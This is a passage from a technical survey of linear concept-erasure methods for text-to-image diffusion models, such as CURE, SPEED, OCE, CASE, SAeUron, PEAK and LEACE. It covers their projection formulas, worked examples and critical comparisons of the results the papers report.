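The compromise in the middle row is cheaper overall than either extreme.

Everything left of t after the erasure lies along r, so the amount left is not a reliable measure of failure. If t is "cat" and r is "dog", the leftover may produce a dog. In the earlier worked example, the concept prompt (10, 3, 2) and its neutral twin (10, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.96, so projecting out the concept prompt would remove 92% of the neutral prompt's squared length. Subtracting the component along the neutral prompt first leaves (0, 3, 0), which is exactly the concept axis. Removing that axis turns the concept prompt into the neutral one, which has none of the concept but still has 92% of the concept prompt's squared length.

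Protecting several concepts is riskier than protecting one because the target may be a combination of them. In the plane of animals used earlier, "cat" is the sum of "dog" and "horse". If both are protected, "cat" lies entirely within their span, and the projection can't change it. ItD can fail similarly if subtracting the shared features leaves none to erase.

### Adding back what the concepts share

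Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, apply SVD to the token embeddings of prompts for the target and, separately, to those of prompts for retained concepts. From the two sets of directions they build matrices P_f (forget) and P_r (retain), and combine them into

I − P_f + P_f P_r

The second term removes the target subspace, and the third restores the part it shares with the retained subspace. Like SAFER, CURE folds the result into the key and value matrices.

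With one direction for each concept, P_f is t tᵀ and P_r is r rᵀ. In the example with s = 0.6, the operator leaves r unchanged and shrinks t to 0.36 t. This is shorter than the (0.6, 0) that the protected projection leaves, but it still points in the cat direction, t, whereas (0.6, 0) points in the dog direction, r.

For two vectors, the operator equals I − t(t − s r)ᵀ. Dividing the subtracted term by 1 − s² would delete t completely and still leave r unchanged, but it would also magnify the edit's effect on every other concept, by a factor of about 50 at s = 0.99.

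CURE also weights the singular directions instead of removing each one in full. If a direction accounts for a share q of the total sum of squares, its weight is

w(q) = αq / ((α − 1)q + 1)

With α = 1, the weight is q. As α grows, all weights approach 1, which gives an ordinary projection. At α = 2, a direction that accounts for half of the sum of squares has a weight of 0.67, and one that accounts for 5% has a weight of about 0.1.

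Das Biswas and colleagues tested the effect of α by erasing "cat" from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They generated 100 images of cats and eight other animals, including four big cats, and asked GPT-4o to identify the animals.

| α | Cats recognised | Other animals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 96% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |
| 5 | 6% | 86% |
| 100 | 0% | 86% |
| ∞ | 0% | 52% |

In the last row, removing every direction that the cat prompts span makes nearly half of the other animals unrecognisable, because they share some of those directions. At α = 2, the edit removes most of the cats with little damage. Das Biswas and colleagues use this value for everything except unsafe content, where they set α to 5.

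CURE's main tests on objects, styles and nudity use no retained concepts, so P_r is zero and CURE becomes a weighted version of SAFER's projection. In the object test, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 1.3% on the target and rose from 78.2% to 79.6% on the other nine classes. This is a good result for the weighting, but it doesn't test the term that restores shared directions.

### Changing weights only in free directions

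A projection can only remove part of an embedding, but a more general edit of the key and value matrices can set how the layers respond to the target. UCE assigns each target an anchor, such as "dog" for Snoopy, and fits a new matrix to give the target the anchor's key or value, with a penalty for changing the responses to retained concepts. Because UCE minimises the sum of the two errors, some of each generally remains.

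Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, replace the penalty with a constraint. They put the retained embeddings into the columns of a matrix R and apply SVD to R Rᵀ. The singular vectors with a singular value of zero span the null space, which contains the directions that no retained embedding uses. If P is the projection onto these directions, any change of the form ΔW P satisfies

(ΔW P) r = 0

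for every retained embedding r. Gradient projection off retained concepts imposes the same constraint one training step at a time, whereas SPEED imposes it in a single calculation.

*Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* uses this constraint too. Its first projection, which is optional, constructs the anchor a by projecting the target t onto the span of some safe concepts. The second restricts the weight change to the free directions. With x = P t as the free part of the target, the smallest change that does the job is

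ΔW = W(a − t) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Applying this change to t gives exactly W(a − t), so the edited matrix maps the target to the anchor's original output. Every retained embedding keeps its old output. Both results hold even if x, the target's free part, is small, but dividing by ‖x‖² then makes the weight change large.

The edit can also change a concept that nobody put on the list. If the retained concept is (1, 0, 0) and the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then x, the part of the target orthogonal to the retained concept, is (0, 0.8, 0). For an unlisted concept with the embedding c = (0, 0.5, 0.87), the response changes by xᵀc/‖x‖² = 0.63 times as much as the response to the target. If the target's cosine with the retained concept is 0.99 instead of 0.6, x shrinks to (0, 0.14, 0) and the factor rises to 3.5, so the unlisted concept changes far more than the target. For that same target, the smallest unconstrained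 edit would give a factor of only 0.07.

SPEED limits this problem by also penalising the size of the weight change. For a single target, the penalty means that the response moves only a fraction

‖x‖² / (1 + ‖x‖²)

of the way to the anchor's. When x is small, the edit hardly changes the target at all. The double-projection formula thus risks damage to unlisted concepts, and SPEED's risks incomplete erasure.

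SPEED's results on single objects fit this description. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* compares it with other methods on five CIFAR-10 classes, using v1.4. After erasure with SPEED, CLIP still recognised 57.78% of the airplanes and 38.48% of the birds, but only 0.36% of the cats. CLIP recognised the retained classes in 98.47% of images on average, compared with 98.69% for the unedited model. These results are only suggestive, because a poor choice of anchor could also explain the airplane figure.

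### When no direction is completely free

A long list of retained concepts may leave no singular value at exactly zero. The double-projection method then protects only the k leading singular directions of the retained embeddings and treats the rest as free. For each retained embedding rᵢ, the paper proves that the response changes by at most

‖(W′ − W) rᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Z‖ · σₖ₊₁

Here W′ is the edited matrix, σₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value that the edit doesn't protect, and Z is the weight change expressed in the free directions. For one target, ‖Z‖ is ‖W(a − t)‖/‖x‖. Protecting more directions lowers σₖ₊₁ but also shrinks x, which raises ‖Z‖. The bound therefore doesn't necessarily improve as k grows.

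The protection also covers only the listed embeddings. The vector for "church" in a user's sentence differs from the listed one because the encoder mixes in the word's position and the words before it. According to the paper, this is why the edit still harms retained concepts in practice. On ten object classes in v1.4, the edit lowered a classifier's accuracy on the target from 85.9% to 0.8%, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points. With UCE, accuracy on the target fell to 7.8%, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 6.7 points.

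Much of UCE's deficit in erasure comes from "golf ball" and "cassette player". UCE's published code takes the embedding of only the last token of a phrase, so in this test it redirected "ball" towards "sphere" but left "golf" unchanged. Without these two classes, the targets average 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for double projections. The difference in damage to other classes is more convincing than the difference in erasure.

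The paper also edits FLUX, a newer model, at its embedding layers, before position and context enter. Target accuracy fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, and the other classes lost only 0.6 points. (The text puts UCE's loss at 23.9%, but that is UCE's remaining target accuracy. Its loss on other classes was 2.2 points.)

When the list of concepts to retain is long, SPEED protects only some of them. It first computes an edit without any protection and measures how much this changes each retained concept. It then drops the concepts whose change is below average, so that they don't use up free directions. This filter can drop concepts that need protection, because the protected edit may affect different concepts from the unprotected one. In the calculation above, the third concept would have changed by a factor of only 0.07 without protection, so the filter could easily drop it, but protecting the first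 concept raised the factor to 3.5. SPEED's penalty on large weight changes doesn't lower this factor, because it shrinks the changes to the target and to the third concept in the same proportion.

Li and colleagues then add variants of the concepts that remain on SPEED's list. They perturb each embedding with random noise, but only in directions that have little effect on the original weight matrix's output. The layer therefore produces nearly the same output for the variants as for the original concepts, and the variants add only a limited number of protected dimensions. A separate constraint fixes the layer's output for the start token, which is sensible because that token's vector occurs in every prompt.

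### Moving the target to a nearby concept

The choice of anchor also affects how much damage an edit does, since a nearby anchor requires a smaller change to the weights. *SuMa* looks for nearby anchors for narrow targets, such as one famous cat or one breed of dog. It repeats textual inversion and erasure over several rounds, and in each round it keeps two versions of the learned word. The version from the end of training represents the target, while the version from an early step tends to represent something more general, such as an ordinary cat.

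SuMa runs both sets of words through the text encoder and each layer's key and value matrices. The results span a target subspace and a reference subspace. SuMa then fine-tunes the matrices so that the target subspace maps onto the reference subspace, while the layers' response to the reference words stays the same. For Grumpy Cat, the early word was 0.98 from the target word, and the typed name was 1.22 from it. For the robot R2D2, the distances were 0.64 and 1.23.

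One experiment in the paper supports using a subspace instead of a single direction. It used STEREO, which collects learned words in the same way and then erases them together. An attack that learns a new word recovered the concept in 85.32% of cases when STEREO erased two words and in 3.21% when it erased three, so the third word covered much of what the first two had missed.

SuMa reports attack success rates similar to STEREO's, with image quality close to that of gentler methods. In one example, it turns a garbage truck into a semi-trailer truck. Choosing such a similar substitute should preserve the model's ability to generate other trucks, but a substitute for a copyrighted character may resemble the original too closely to count as erasure.

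### Rotating keys and values

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure* (OCE) multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. A small experiment with the concept "cat" motivates the method. Halving the key and value weights hardly affected the images, whereas a small rotation of a whole layer clearly changed their content. Rotating each column of the matrix separately ruined the images. This suggests that directions and angles matter, but a shared rotation moves the keys and values of every concept, so the experiment doesn't show that a rotation can affect only "cat".

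An orthogonal edit has an unusual limitation. For any two embeddings, the angle between their keys is the same before and after it. If the target's key is at 50 degrees to that of a retained concept and the anchor's key is at 70 degrees, no rotation can move the target onto the anchor while leaving the retained key in place. OCE therefore finds the best compromise, which is the Q that minimises

‖QWT − WA‖² + ‖QWR − WR‖²

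The columns of T, A and R are the target, anchor and retained embeddings. This is a standard problem that an SVD solves exactly.

When there are many targets, OCE replaces the first term with a comparison between subspaces, so it no longer has to match each target to its own anchor. In a test that erased 100 celebrities, this change reduced recognition of the targets from 7.59% to 3.44% and raised recognition of retained celebrities from 91.37% to 94.42%.

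The retained part of the formula also includes an average over the token embeddings of 30,000 MS-COCO captions. Leaving it out barely changed recognition of retained celebrities (94.32%) but worsened the FID on everyday captions from 18.33 to 22.76.

### Correcting only the values

The program can also protect retained concepts after the text embeddings have passed through the value matrix. Let b be the target's value vector, and let the columns of B be the values of a small bank of retained concepts. A corrected direction is

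b′ = b − B(BᵀB + λI)⁻¹Bᵀb

The program then removes the component along b′ from every value. With λ = 0, the retained values in the bank don't change. As λ grows, the correction disappears and the edit becomes an ordinary removal of b. In the example at the start of this section, λ = 1 gives the middle row of the table.

This edit does not change the keys, so in the first edited layer each image location gives each token the same weight as before, and only the content it receives changes. Protecting values is also more direct than protecting embeddings, because a small difference between two embeddings may lie in a direction that the value matrix amplifies. But each cross-attention layer has its own value matrix, so each layer needs its own corrected direction.

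### Protecting features instead of prompts

*OrthoEraser* uses an SAE to find what needs protection. The SAE represents activations from the tenth layer, apparently of the text encoder, with 3,072 features. To choose which features to erase, the method scores each one by multiplying how often it is active by its average activation. It computes this score on nudity prompts and on harmless ones, then selects the features with the largest differences between the two.

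To find features at risk, it subtracts the erased features' contribution from the activations and runs the SAE again. The remaining features whose activations change most are called coupled features. If d is the combined contribution of the erased features, and the columns of an orthonormal matrix V span the coupled features' directions, the edit subtracts a multiple of

d* = (I − V Vᵀ) d

This is the protected projection from the start of the section, with features in place of r. It is hard to decide which coupled features are harmless. If nudity is split across several features and one of them narrowly misses the list of features to erase, that feature may well be among the most strongly coupled, and the projection would then protect part of the target.

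On v1.4, OrthoEraser reduced I2P detections from 646 to 5, while the CLIP score on MS-COCO captions fell from 31.34 to 31.33. The projection may not be the main reason the CLIP score barely changed. Since d contains only active features, a caption that activates none of the nudity features doesn't change, with or without the projection.

The paper also reports an FID of 1.15 relative to the unedited model's images, compared with 16.64 for the next-best method. This gap is hard to trust because the same table gives UCE an FID of 22.87 and ESD one of 16.88, while Das Biswas and colleagues measured 1.81 and 3.73 for these methods relative to v1.4. The erased concepts may differ between the two papers, but such large discrepancies suggest that the reference images or the number of images differ too.

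### Comparing the results

The table below gives one result per method, all for v1.4. SPEED's figures come from OCE's paper, and the other figures come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Estimated from text | Where the edit acts | Target | Retained concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Weighted target directions, optionally retained ones | Key and value matrices | Ten objects: 78.2% → 1.3% | Other objects: 78.2% → 79.6% |
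| Double projections | Anchor and free directions | Key and value matrices | Ten objects: 85.9% → 0.8% | Other objects: 85.9% → 83.5% |
| SPEED | Free directions of a filtered list | Key and value matrices | 100 celebrities: 99.17% → 5.21% | Other celebrities: 97.51% → 92.67% |
| OCE | Target, anchor and retained embeddings | Key and value matrices, by rotation | 100 celebrities: 99.17% → 3.44% | Other celebrities: 97.51% → 94.42% |
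| SuMa | Subspaces from learned words | Key and value matrices, by fine-tuning | Attack success similar to STEREO's | Image quality similar to gentler methods |
| OrthoEraser | Erased and coupled SAE features | Activations at layer 10 | I2P detections: 646 → 5 | CLIP score: 31.34 → 31.33 |

Only OCE and SPEED were tested in the same way here. CURE and double projections use the same ten object classes, but their scores aren't comparable because the double-projection paper merges similar labels, such as "cassette player" and "tape player". Merging raises the unedited model's accuracy on cassette players from 15.6% in CURE's test to 78.0%.

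UCE's results show how much such choices matter. After UCE erased golf balls, the classifier still recognised them in 56% of the double-projection paper's images but only 0.8% of CURE's. The averages for other classes also differ, with a loss of 6.7 points in one paper and a gain of 1.6 in the other. A difference of two or three points between methods from separate papers is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

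### How many concepts fit

If the retained embeddings span k of the 768 dimensions, an edit can use the 768 − k dimensions outside their span. For it to give every target its own anchor's response without changing any retained response, the parts of the targets outside that span should be linearly independent. The number of target vectors plus k therefore can't exceed 768, unless some of these requirements happen to agree.

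One hundred targets and one hundred retained celebrities fit easily if each needs only one vector. But ordinary captions contain thousands of different token vectors, and protecting them all exactly could easily use up every dimension. Problems start before that point, because protecting more dimensions leaves less of each target outside them. A target in a random direction would keep about 87% of its squared length outside 100 protected dimensions, but only 9% outside 700. This share shrinks much faster when the retained concepts resemble the target.

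OCE's paper tests erasure of 10, 50 and 100 celebrities with v1.4. It generates about 500 images each for the targets and for 100 retained celebrities, and runs a celebrity detector on them. Each cell gives the recognition rate for the targets, then for the retained celebrities.

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 0.61% / 96.92% | 2.66% / 95.91% | 3.44% / 94.42% |
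| SPEED | 3.22% / 96.52% | 4.00% / 95.07% | 5.21% / 92.67% |
| MACE | 1.86% / 96.72% | 3.82% / 93.23% | 8.02% / 91.60% |
| UCE | 2.45% / 90.89% | 38.90% / 88.31% | 58.67% / 76.79% |
| RECE | 0.30% / 80.04% | 0.00% / 36.19% | 0.00% / 21.78% |

UCE gets worse at both tasks as the list grows, as expected when a single least-squares fit has to satisfy more conflicting constraints. RECE, which extends UCE to resist adversarial prompts, erases every target but also ruins most of the retained celebrities. OCE, SPEED and MACE perform far better. OCE's lead over SPEED at 100 celebrities is about nine images in each group, so it could be partly chance.

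The detector also misses some of the damage. As the number of erasures rose from 10 to 100, recognition of retained celebrities fell by only 2.5 points with OCE and 3.9 with SPEED. But the edited models' images for everyday captions moved further from the unedited model's, with the FID between them rising from about 11 to 18 for both methods.

Das Biswas and colleagues also use CURE to erase up to 1,000 artists, this time with a set of retained concepts. They report that other artworks begin to differ from the original model's at about 50 erased artists but stay close to them up to about 100, after which interference increases. The CLIP scores stay stable even as the pictures change, which they credit to the retained set.

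CURE's weights may also help preserve other artworks. Since w(q) is never more than αq and the shares q add up to one, the weights of all the target directions add up to at most α. At α = 2, the edit can remove at most the equivalent of two full directions, however many artists are on the list. If the program puts 1,000 artists into one SVD and they spread evenly over 500 directions, each direction has a weight of only 0.4%. Other artworks would then survive partly because the edit barely erases any single artist. Raising α would erase each artist more fully, but it would also remove more of what the artists share with everyone else.

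## Whether text embeddings are the right place to estimate a concept

CURE, SPEED and OCE edit the denoiser's key and value matrices, but they use text embeddings to estimate what to change. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CASE, argues that the estimate should come from the denoiser's activations while it draws the concept. SAeUron and PEAK look for sparse features in those activations. Most results below come from the methods' own papers, on Stable Diffusion v1.4 or the closely related v1.5.

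### The case for the text embedding

Tian and colleagues give several reasons for placing ItD in the text encoder. The text embedding carries the prompt's meaning to the denoiser, so removing a concept from the embedding should be enough. The text encoder also runs only once per image, whereas the denoiser runs at every step, and they warn that even a small change to the denoiser can lead to unexpected results over fifty steps. They add that many edits of the denoiser already target its key and value matrices, which process only text.

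*TEA* includes a proof that supports the first reason. An unedited denoiser learns about the prompt only through the text embedding. Let R_c be the share of images that show the concept when the prompts ask for it, and R_a the same share for harmless prompts. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + ½ d

where d is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a sufficiently broad class can find between the two groups of embeddings. If the best classifier flags 30% of the concept embeddings and 10% of the harmless ones, d is 0.4, so the concept can appear at most 20 percentage points more often in the first group. If no classifier can tell the groups apart, prompts that ask for the concept produce it no more often than harmless prompts do.

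The bound is an average over a chosen set of prompts, so it gives no guarantee for an adversarial prompt outside that set. The bound also doesn't help if R_a is high, because the model then generates the concept even when the user hasn't asked for it.

The argument about errors building up is weaker. The denoiser uses the edited embedding at all fifty steps, so a mistake in the embedding also affects every step. CE-SDWV's component suppression changes only the text embedding, and it still made everyday images noticeably worse.

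### How each layer mixes the same text

If a_j is the attention weight on token j and e_j is its embedding, a cross-attention layer's output at one image location is

h = Σ a_j W_V e_j

Moon and colleagues call h the activation. The embeddings stay fixed for a given prompt, but the attention weights depend on the layer, the location and the partly denoised image. Moon and colleagues argue that directions estimated from text alone may therefore miss some of the ways a concept appears during denoising.

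Suppose a character's name has the value (1, 0) and a padding token has the value (0.6, 0.8). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the layer returns (0.92, 0.16). With the weights reversed, it returns (0.68, 0.64), which is 33 degrees away from the first output. Projecting out the first output's direction would leave 55% of the second output's length.

However, both outputs lie in the span of the two value vectors. A text basis that included every token of the prompt would therefore cover all possible mixtures (in a layer with several attention heads, this holds for each head separately), but it would also cover everything else in the prompt. Activations can help by showing which few mixtures the denoiser uses, but they are still made entirely of text vectors, and the picture determines only the weights.

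A second objection is that an image can contain things that the text doesn't mention. Cywiński and Deja have evidence that the denoiser can represent an object that is absent from its current text input. Using about two selected features per object, they could identify the object in the picture from activations in the empty-prompt pass of classifier-free guidance. This information must have come from the latent, which the real prompt had shaped in earlier steps.

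Editing the text embedding from the first denoising step onward should keep a requested object out of the latent. This gives less control over unrequested details that the denoiser adds because they were common in similar training pictures, such as bare skin in a bathing scene.

### What the probing experiment measured

For each target, Moon and colleagues used six short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu". They applied SVD to the prompts' text embeddings and, separately, to activations collected while v1.5 generated the images. Each time, they kept the leading directions that together accounted for 95% of the variance. They then projected prompts onto each basis and trained a linear classifier to separate the target from nine other concepts of the same kind, described with the same templates.

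The test used more varied prompts about the target. Recall is the share of these prompts that the classifier assigned to the target.

| Basis | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 6 vectors | 10.7% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Activations, 6 vectors | 58.0% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Activations, 600 vectors | 58.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

The activation basis has about five times the recall of the text basis, even when both come from six vectors. But recall alone doesn't show which is better, because a classifier that always predicted the target would have 100% recall. Moon and colleagues don't report false positives, so we can't tell how often either classifier mistakes another character for Pikachu. The text classifier's low recall could also be partly due to a badly placed cutoff. It had six positive prompts and 54 negative ones, which could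 make it less likely to assign an unfamiliar prompt to the target. Comparing the classifiers at the same false-positive rate would test this.

The text baseline was also weak. The six prompts differ by only a few words, so their embeddings probably vary little. Moon and colleagues don't mention centring the vectors before SVD. Without centring, the part that all prompts share could pass the 95% threshold alone, as in the earlier worked example, and the text basis would be a single, poorly chosen direction. A large set of varied sentences, like the one Tu and colleagues used, would have been a stronger baseline, as would the differences between embeddings of prompts with and without the target.

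Moon and colleagues replaced the templates with 6 to 50 natural sentences in a test of erasing Pikachu, which improved suppression with both bases. With the text basis, adding more sentences strengthened suppression but did more damage to other characters. The activation basis suppressed Pikachu well with only a few sentences, and retention improved as they added more. The templates therefore explain some of the text basis's weakness, but probably not all of it.

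### From activations to an edit

CASE generates images for each prompt from ten random starting latents, with ten denoising steps each. In every cross-attention layer, it averages the activations over the image locations and stacks the results. SVD then gives a subspace for the target, with projection P_F, and another for the retained concepts, with projection P_R. CASE combines them into

E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

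This is the same formula as CURE's, but each layer has its own version. Moon and colleagues derive it as the matrix closest to I − P_F that leaves every vector in the retained subspace unchanged. They left-multiply both the key and value matrices by E.

Applying E to the values makes sense because activations are averages of values, but applying it to the keys is harder to justify. The key matrix maps text into a different space, where the directions estimated from activations have no particular meaning. Changing the keys also changes the attention weights, so the edited layers preserve retained activations less exactly than the formula suggests. Editing only the values would show whether changing the keys helps, but Moon and colleagues don't report that experiment.

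Generated images give a more informative comparison of the two bases than recall does. With the text basis, the target still appeared in 39.2% of images, compared with 13.9% for the activation basis, while retention was almost identical, at 61.3% and 60.6%. When CASE collected activations from a single denoising step, the target appeared in 74.1% of images, about as often as in the unedited model. Using one starting latent instead of ten reduced the target's appearance to 8.8% of images but lowered retention to 53.1%.

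### Ten concepts and a hundred styles

The main test covers three artists, three characters, three celebrities and nudity, with 10,000 prompts for each target. Each cell below gives the share of images in which a detector found the target, followed by the retention score. For nudity, the retention score is for concepts with nearby text embeddings.

| Method | Styles | Characters | Celebrities | Nudity |
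|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.5 | 65.5% / 63.6% | 85.5% / 66.3% | 68.5% / 62.1% | 37.7% / 60.9% |
| CASE | 20.7% / 60.1% | 7.7% / 59.8% | 10.2% / 60.7% | 1.6% / 40.2% |
| CURE | 42.7% / 58.7% | 46.3% / 58.3% | 48.2% / 58.9% | 26.3% / 57.4% |
| UCE | 37.2% / 14.0% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 19.6% / 57.1% |
| AdaVD | 34.7% / 63.7% | 3.7% / 66.7% | 0.0% / 60.6% | 38.2% / 59.3% |

Moon and colleagues rank the methods by a harmonic mean that also includes FID and resistance to Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, and CASE comes first in all four categories. But on ordinary prompts, AdaVD does better than CASE on characters, and it erases celebrities completely with the same retention as CASE. AdaVD projects the target out of the value vectors, which depend only on the prompt. So for names, features determined by the text can be enough.

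CASE's advantage is clearer for styles, nudity and adversarial prompts. For example, the Ring-A-Bell attack brought back the celebrities in 41.6% of images with AdaVD and 4.4% with CASE. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 34.7% of cases with CASE and in at least 83.1% with each of the other seven methods.

The nudity result came with a drop in retention from 60.9% to 40.2%. CASE had no retained concepts in this test, so it removed the whole estimated subspace. This probably included much of what all activations have in common, which P_R would otherwise protect. CASE also estimated nudity from 50 I2P prompts, which gave it examples of indirect wording that a list of words for nudity would not provide.

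Moon and colleagues also erased up to 100 styles at once, again without retained concepts. The table gives the CLIP scores for erased styles, then for retained ones.

| Method | 1 style erased | 10 styles erased | 50 styles erased | 100 styles erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 16.16 / 25.11 | 17.16 / 24.30 | 16.93 / 21.56 | 16.28 / 19.59 |
| CURE | 21.18 / 25.70 | 25.64 / 25.76 | 26.27 / 25.76 | 26.38 / 25.70 |

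CASE has the largest gap between erased and retained styles at every list length, but this shrinks from 8.94 to 3.31 as retained styles deteriorate. CURE's edit, by contrast, barely affects any single style once the list is long, as expected from the fixed limit on its total weight. ItD, which edits only the text encoder, had a gap of 9.14 after erasing 100 artists. The comparison is rough because ItD was tested on v1.4 with different prompts, and its gate left most retained prompts unchanged. Still, the result gives no reason to think that erasing long lists requires activations.

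### Sparse features inside the denoiser

SAeUron trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of a cross-attention block in the denoiser. Cywiński and Deja use one block for objects and the next one for styles, because switching off each block mainly affected the corresponding kind of content. The output is a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each, and each vector is one training example. They collected these vectors at all 50 denoising steps for 81,600 prompts.

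SAeUron edits the denoiser's activations, so a classification by component, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, should not place it in the text encoder with ItD and Concept Steerers. Cywiński and Deja state that they don't modify prompt embeddings, and Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) describe SAeUron in *SAEmnesia* as working after cross-attention.

To choose features for a concept, SAeUron scores each feature by its share of the total average activation on images with the concept, minus its share on images without it. A feature that accounts for 4% of the activation in cat pictures and 0.5% in other pictures scores 0.035. Unlike ItD's subtraction of sets, this score doesn't exclude a feature just because one retained concept also uses it.

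During generation, SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative factor, but only where their activation is above average. It also adds back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This avoids the general damage that ItD uses a gate to prevent.

On UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron's unlearning, in-domain and cross-domain accuracies are 96.76%, 98.70% and 98.10% for styles, and 84.23%, 90.05% and 76.78% for objects. SAeUron does far better than SuppressEOT, the only text-embedding method in Cywiński and Deja's comparison, but CE-SDWV matches SAeUron on styles and beats it on all three object measures. However, the benchmark's fixed template favours text-based methods.

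SAeUron also needs separate settings for each object. *ESSI* (2026) had to repeat the search on 980 images to use the method on another model. Cassano and colleagues train the autoencoder with labels so that each concept gets a single feature. They report that this reduces searching by 96.67%, with an average score of 94.85% across object and style erasure. CE-SDWV's six scores average 97.0%.

PEAK trains similar autoencoders, with only 1,280 features each, on the same two blocks. To find the features for nudity, it compares 100 pairs of prompts that differ in little except nudity. It scores each feature by multiplying its average strength by the share of denoising steps at which it ranks among the strongest. PEAK selects a feature if its score is high for the nudity prompts but not for the neutral ones.

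The selected features respond to specific parts of the picture. Setting two of them to zero reduced detections of armpits from 115 to 21, and setting another to zero reduced detections of bellies from 132 to 37. Prompts seldom mention armpits, so a text feature would probably not offer this control. For the permanent edit, *PEAK* fine-tunes the cross-attention weights for 100 steps to suppress seven features. This left 6 detections on I2P, compared with 619 when the seven features were chosen at random.

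*PEAK* criticises text-side SAEs because adversarial prompts might recover a concept that remains in the denoiser, and Cassano and colleagues raise a similar concern. But *PEAK*'s results tables include neither ItD nor Concept Steerers. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 16.10% of cases against PEAK in *PEAK*'s test and 12.61% against ItD in Tian and colleagues' own test. Against AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder to resist attacks, it succeeded in 16.95% and 21.13% of cases in the same two tests. These figures don't suggest that text-side edits are generally easier to attack. PEAK does preserve ordinary images much better than AdvUnlearn, with a CLIP score of 26.46 compared with 23.96.

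### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, a text encoder from a language model. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), T5 produces up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 18 times as much data as CLIP's 77 vectors of 768. T5 also has no causal mask, so the vectors for words before the target can also contain its meaning. Editing only one encoder leaves the concept in the other.

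*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only CLIP's text encoder. Moving the edited encoder into FLUX reduced images with nudity by nearly half and left the CLIP score on everyday captions unchanged. FLUX's T5 encoder, which was not edited, probably accounts for much of the remaining nudity. Diff-Q, another method that edits the text encoder, had little effect on FLUX.

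These models also use joint attention to exchange information between image patches and text tokens, rather than separate cross-attention layers, as *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) describes. After the first joint-attention layer, the text vectors contain information from both the image and the prompt. Folding a projection into the key and value matrices of later layers is therefore no longer equivalent to projecting the original text embedding. A program can still edit the embedding before it enters the first layer.

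Moon and colleagues compared their two bases by erasing characters from SDXL, which still uses cross-attention, and from FLUX, without protecting any retained concepts. Over much of the range of thresholds they tried, characters erased with the text basis appeared almost as often as in the unedited models. The activation basis removed far more of them on FLUX, and on SDXL it became more effective as they added directions.

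Text embeddings can still be useful for FLUX. The double-projection method erased objects from FLUX almost completely by editing its embedding layers. It redirects each object towards a chosen substitute, whereas Moon and colleagues remove a subspace estimated from a few templates. Their targets also differ, so both results can be right. *EraseAnything++* also reports a linear relationship between text embeddings and attention maps in FLUX, which may help explain why a linear edit to the embeddings can work.

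*PEAK* shows successful erasures on SDXL and FLUX, but only in example images. *TEA* reports the lowest attack success rate among the methods it compares on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It trains the text encoder against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish prompts containing the concept from matched safe prompts. This result is evidence that text-side erasure can work with T5, but not that removing a few linear directions would be enough.

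## What a linear edit can guarantee, and what tests find afterwards

Language researchers removed concepts from embeddings by projection years before Stable Diffusion. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction in word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector, and projected that direction out. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that they could still recover the gender bias from the edited vectors.

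*Null It Out* addressed this with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. But each round removes more of the embedding. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) used INLP to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions.

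### When a linear predictor can only guess

LEACE rests on a theorem about linear predictors, which have the form b + Ax, where x is the embedding and the weights A and constants b are fixed. By this theorem, all classes have the same mean embedding if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

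If every class has the same mean embedding, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's mean embedding, so equal means give every class the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on each class is at least the loss from always guessing that shared average.

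Conversely, if the class means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under cross-entropy. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the means, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

The theorem also explains the 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues used 18 parts of speech, and the means of 18 classes can differ along at most 17 directions.

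### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all embeddings, with and without the concept. W whitens the embeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the whitened directions that vary together with the class labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

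The formula is simpler for a concept that is either present or absent. Let δ be the mean of the concept prompts minus the mean of the neutral prompts, and let C be the covariance matrix of all the embeddings. If C has an inverse, then

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀC⁻¹δ)

The edit changes x only along δ. The fraction determines how far it moves x, and C⁻¹ corrects for anything else that varies with the concept.

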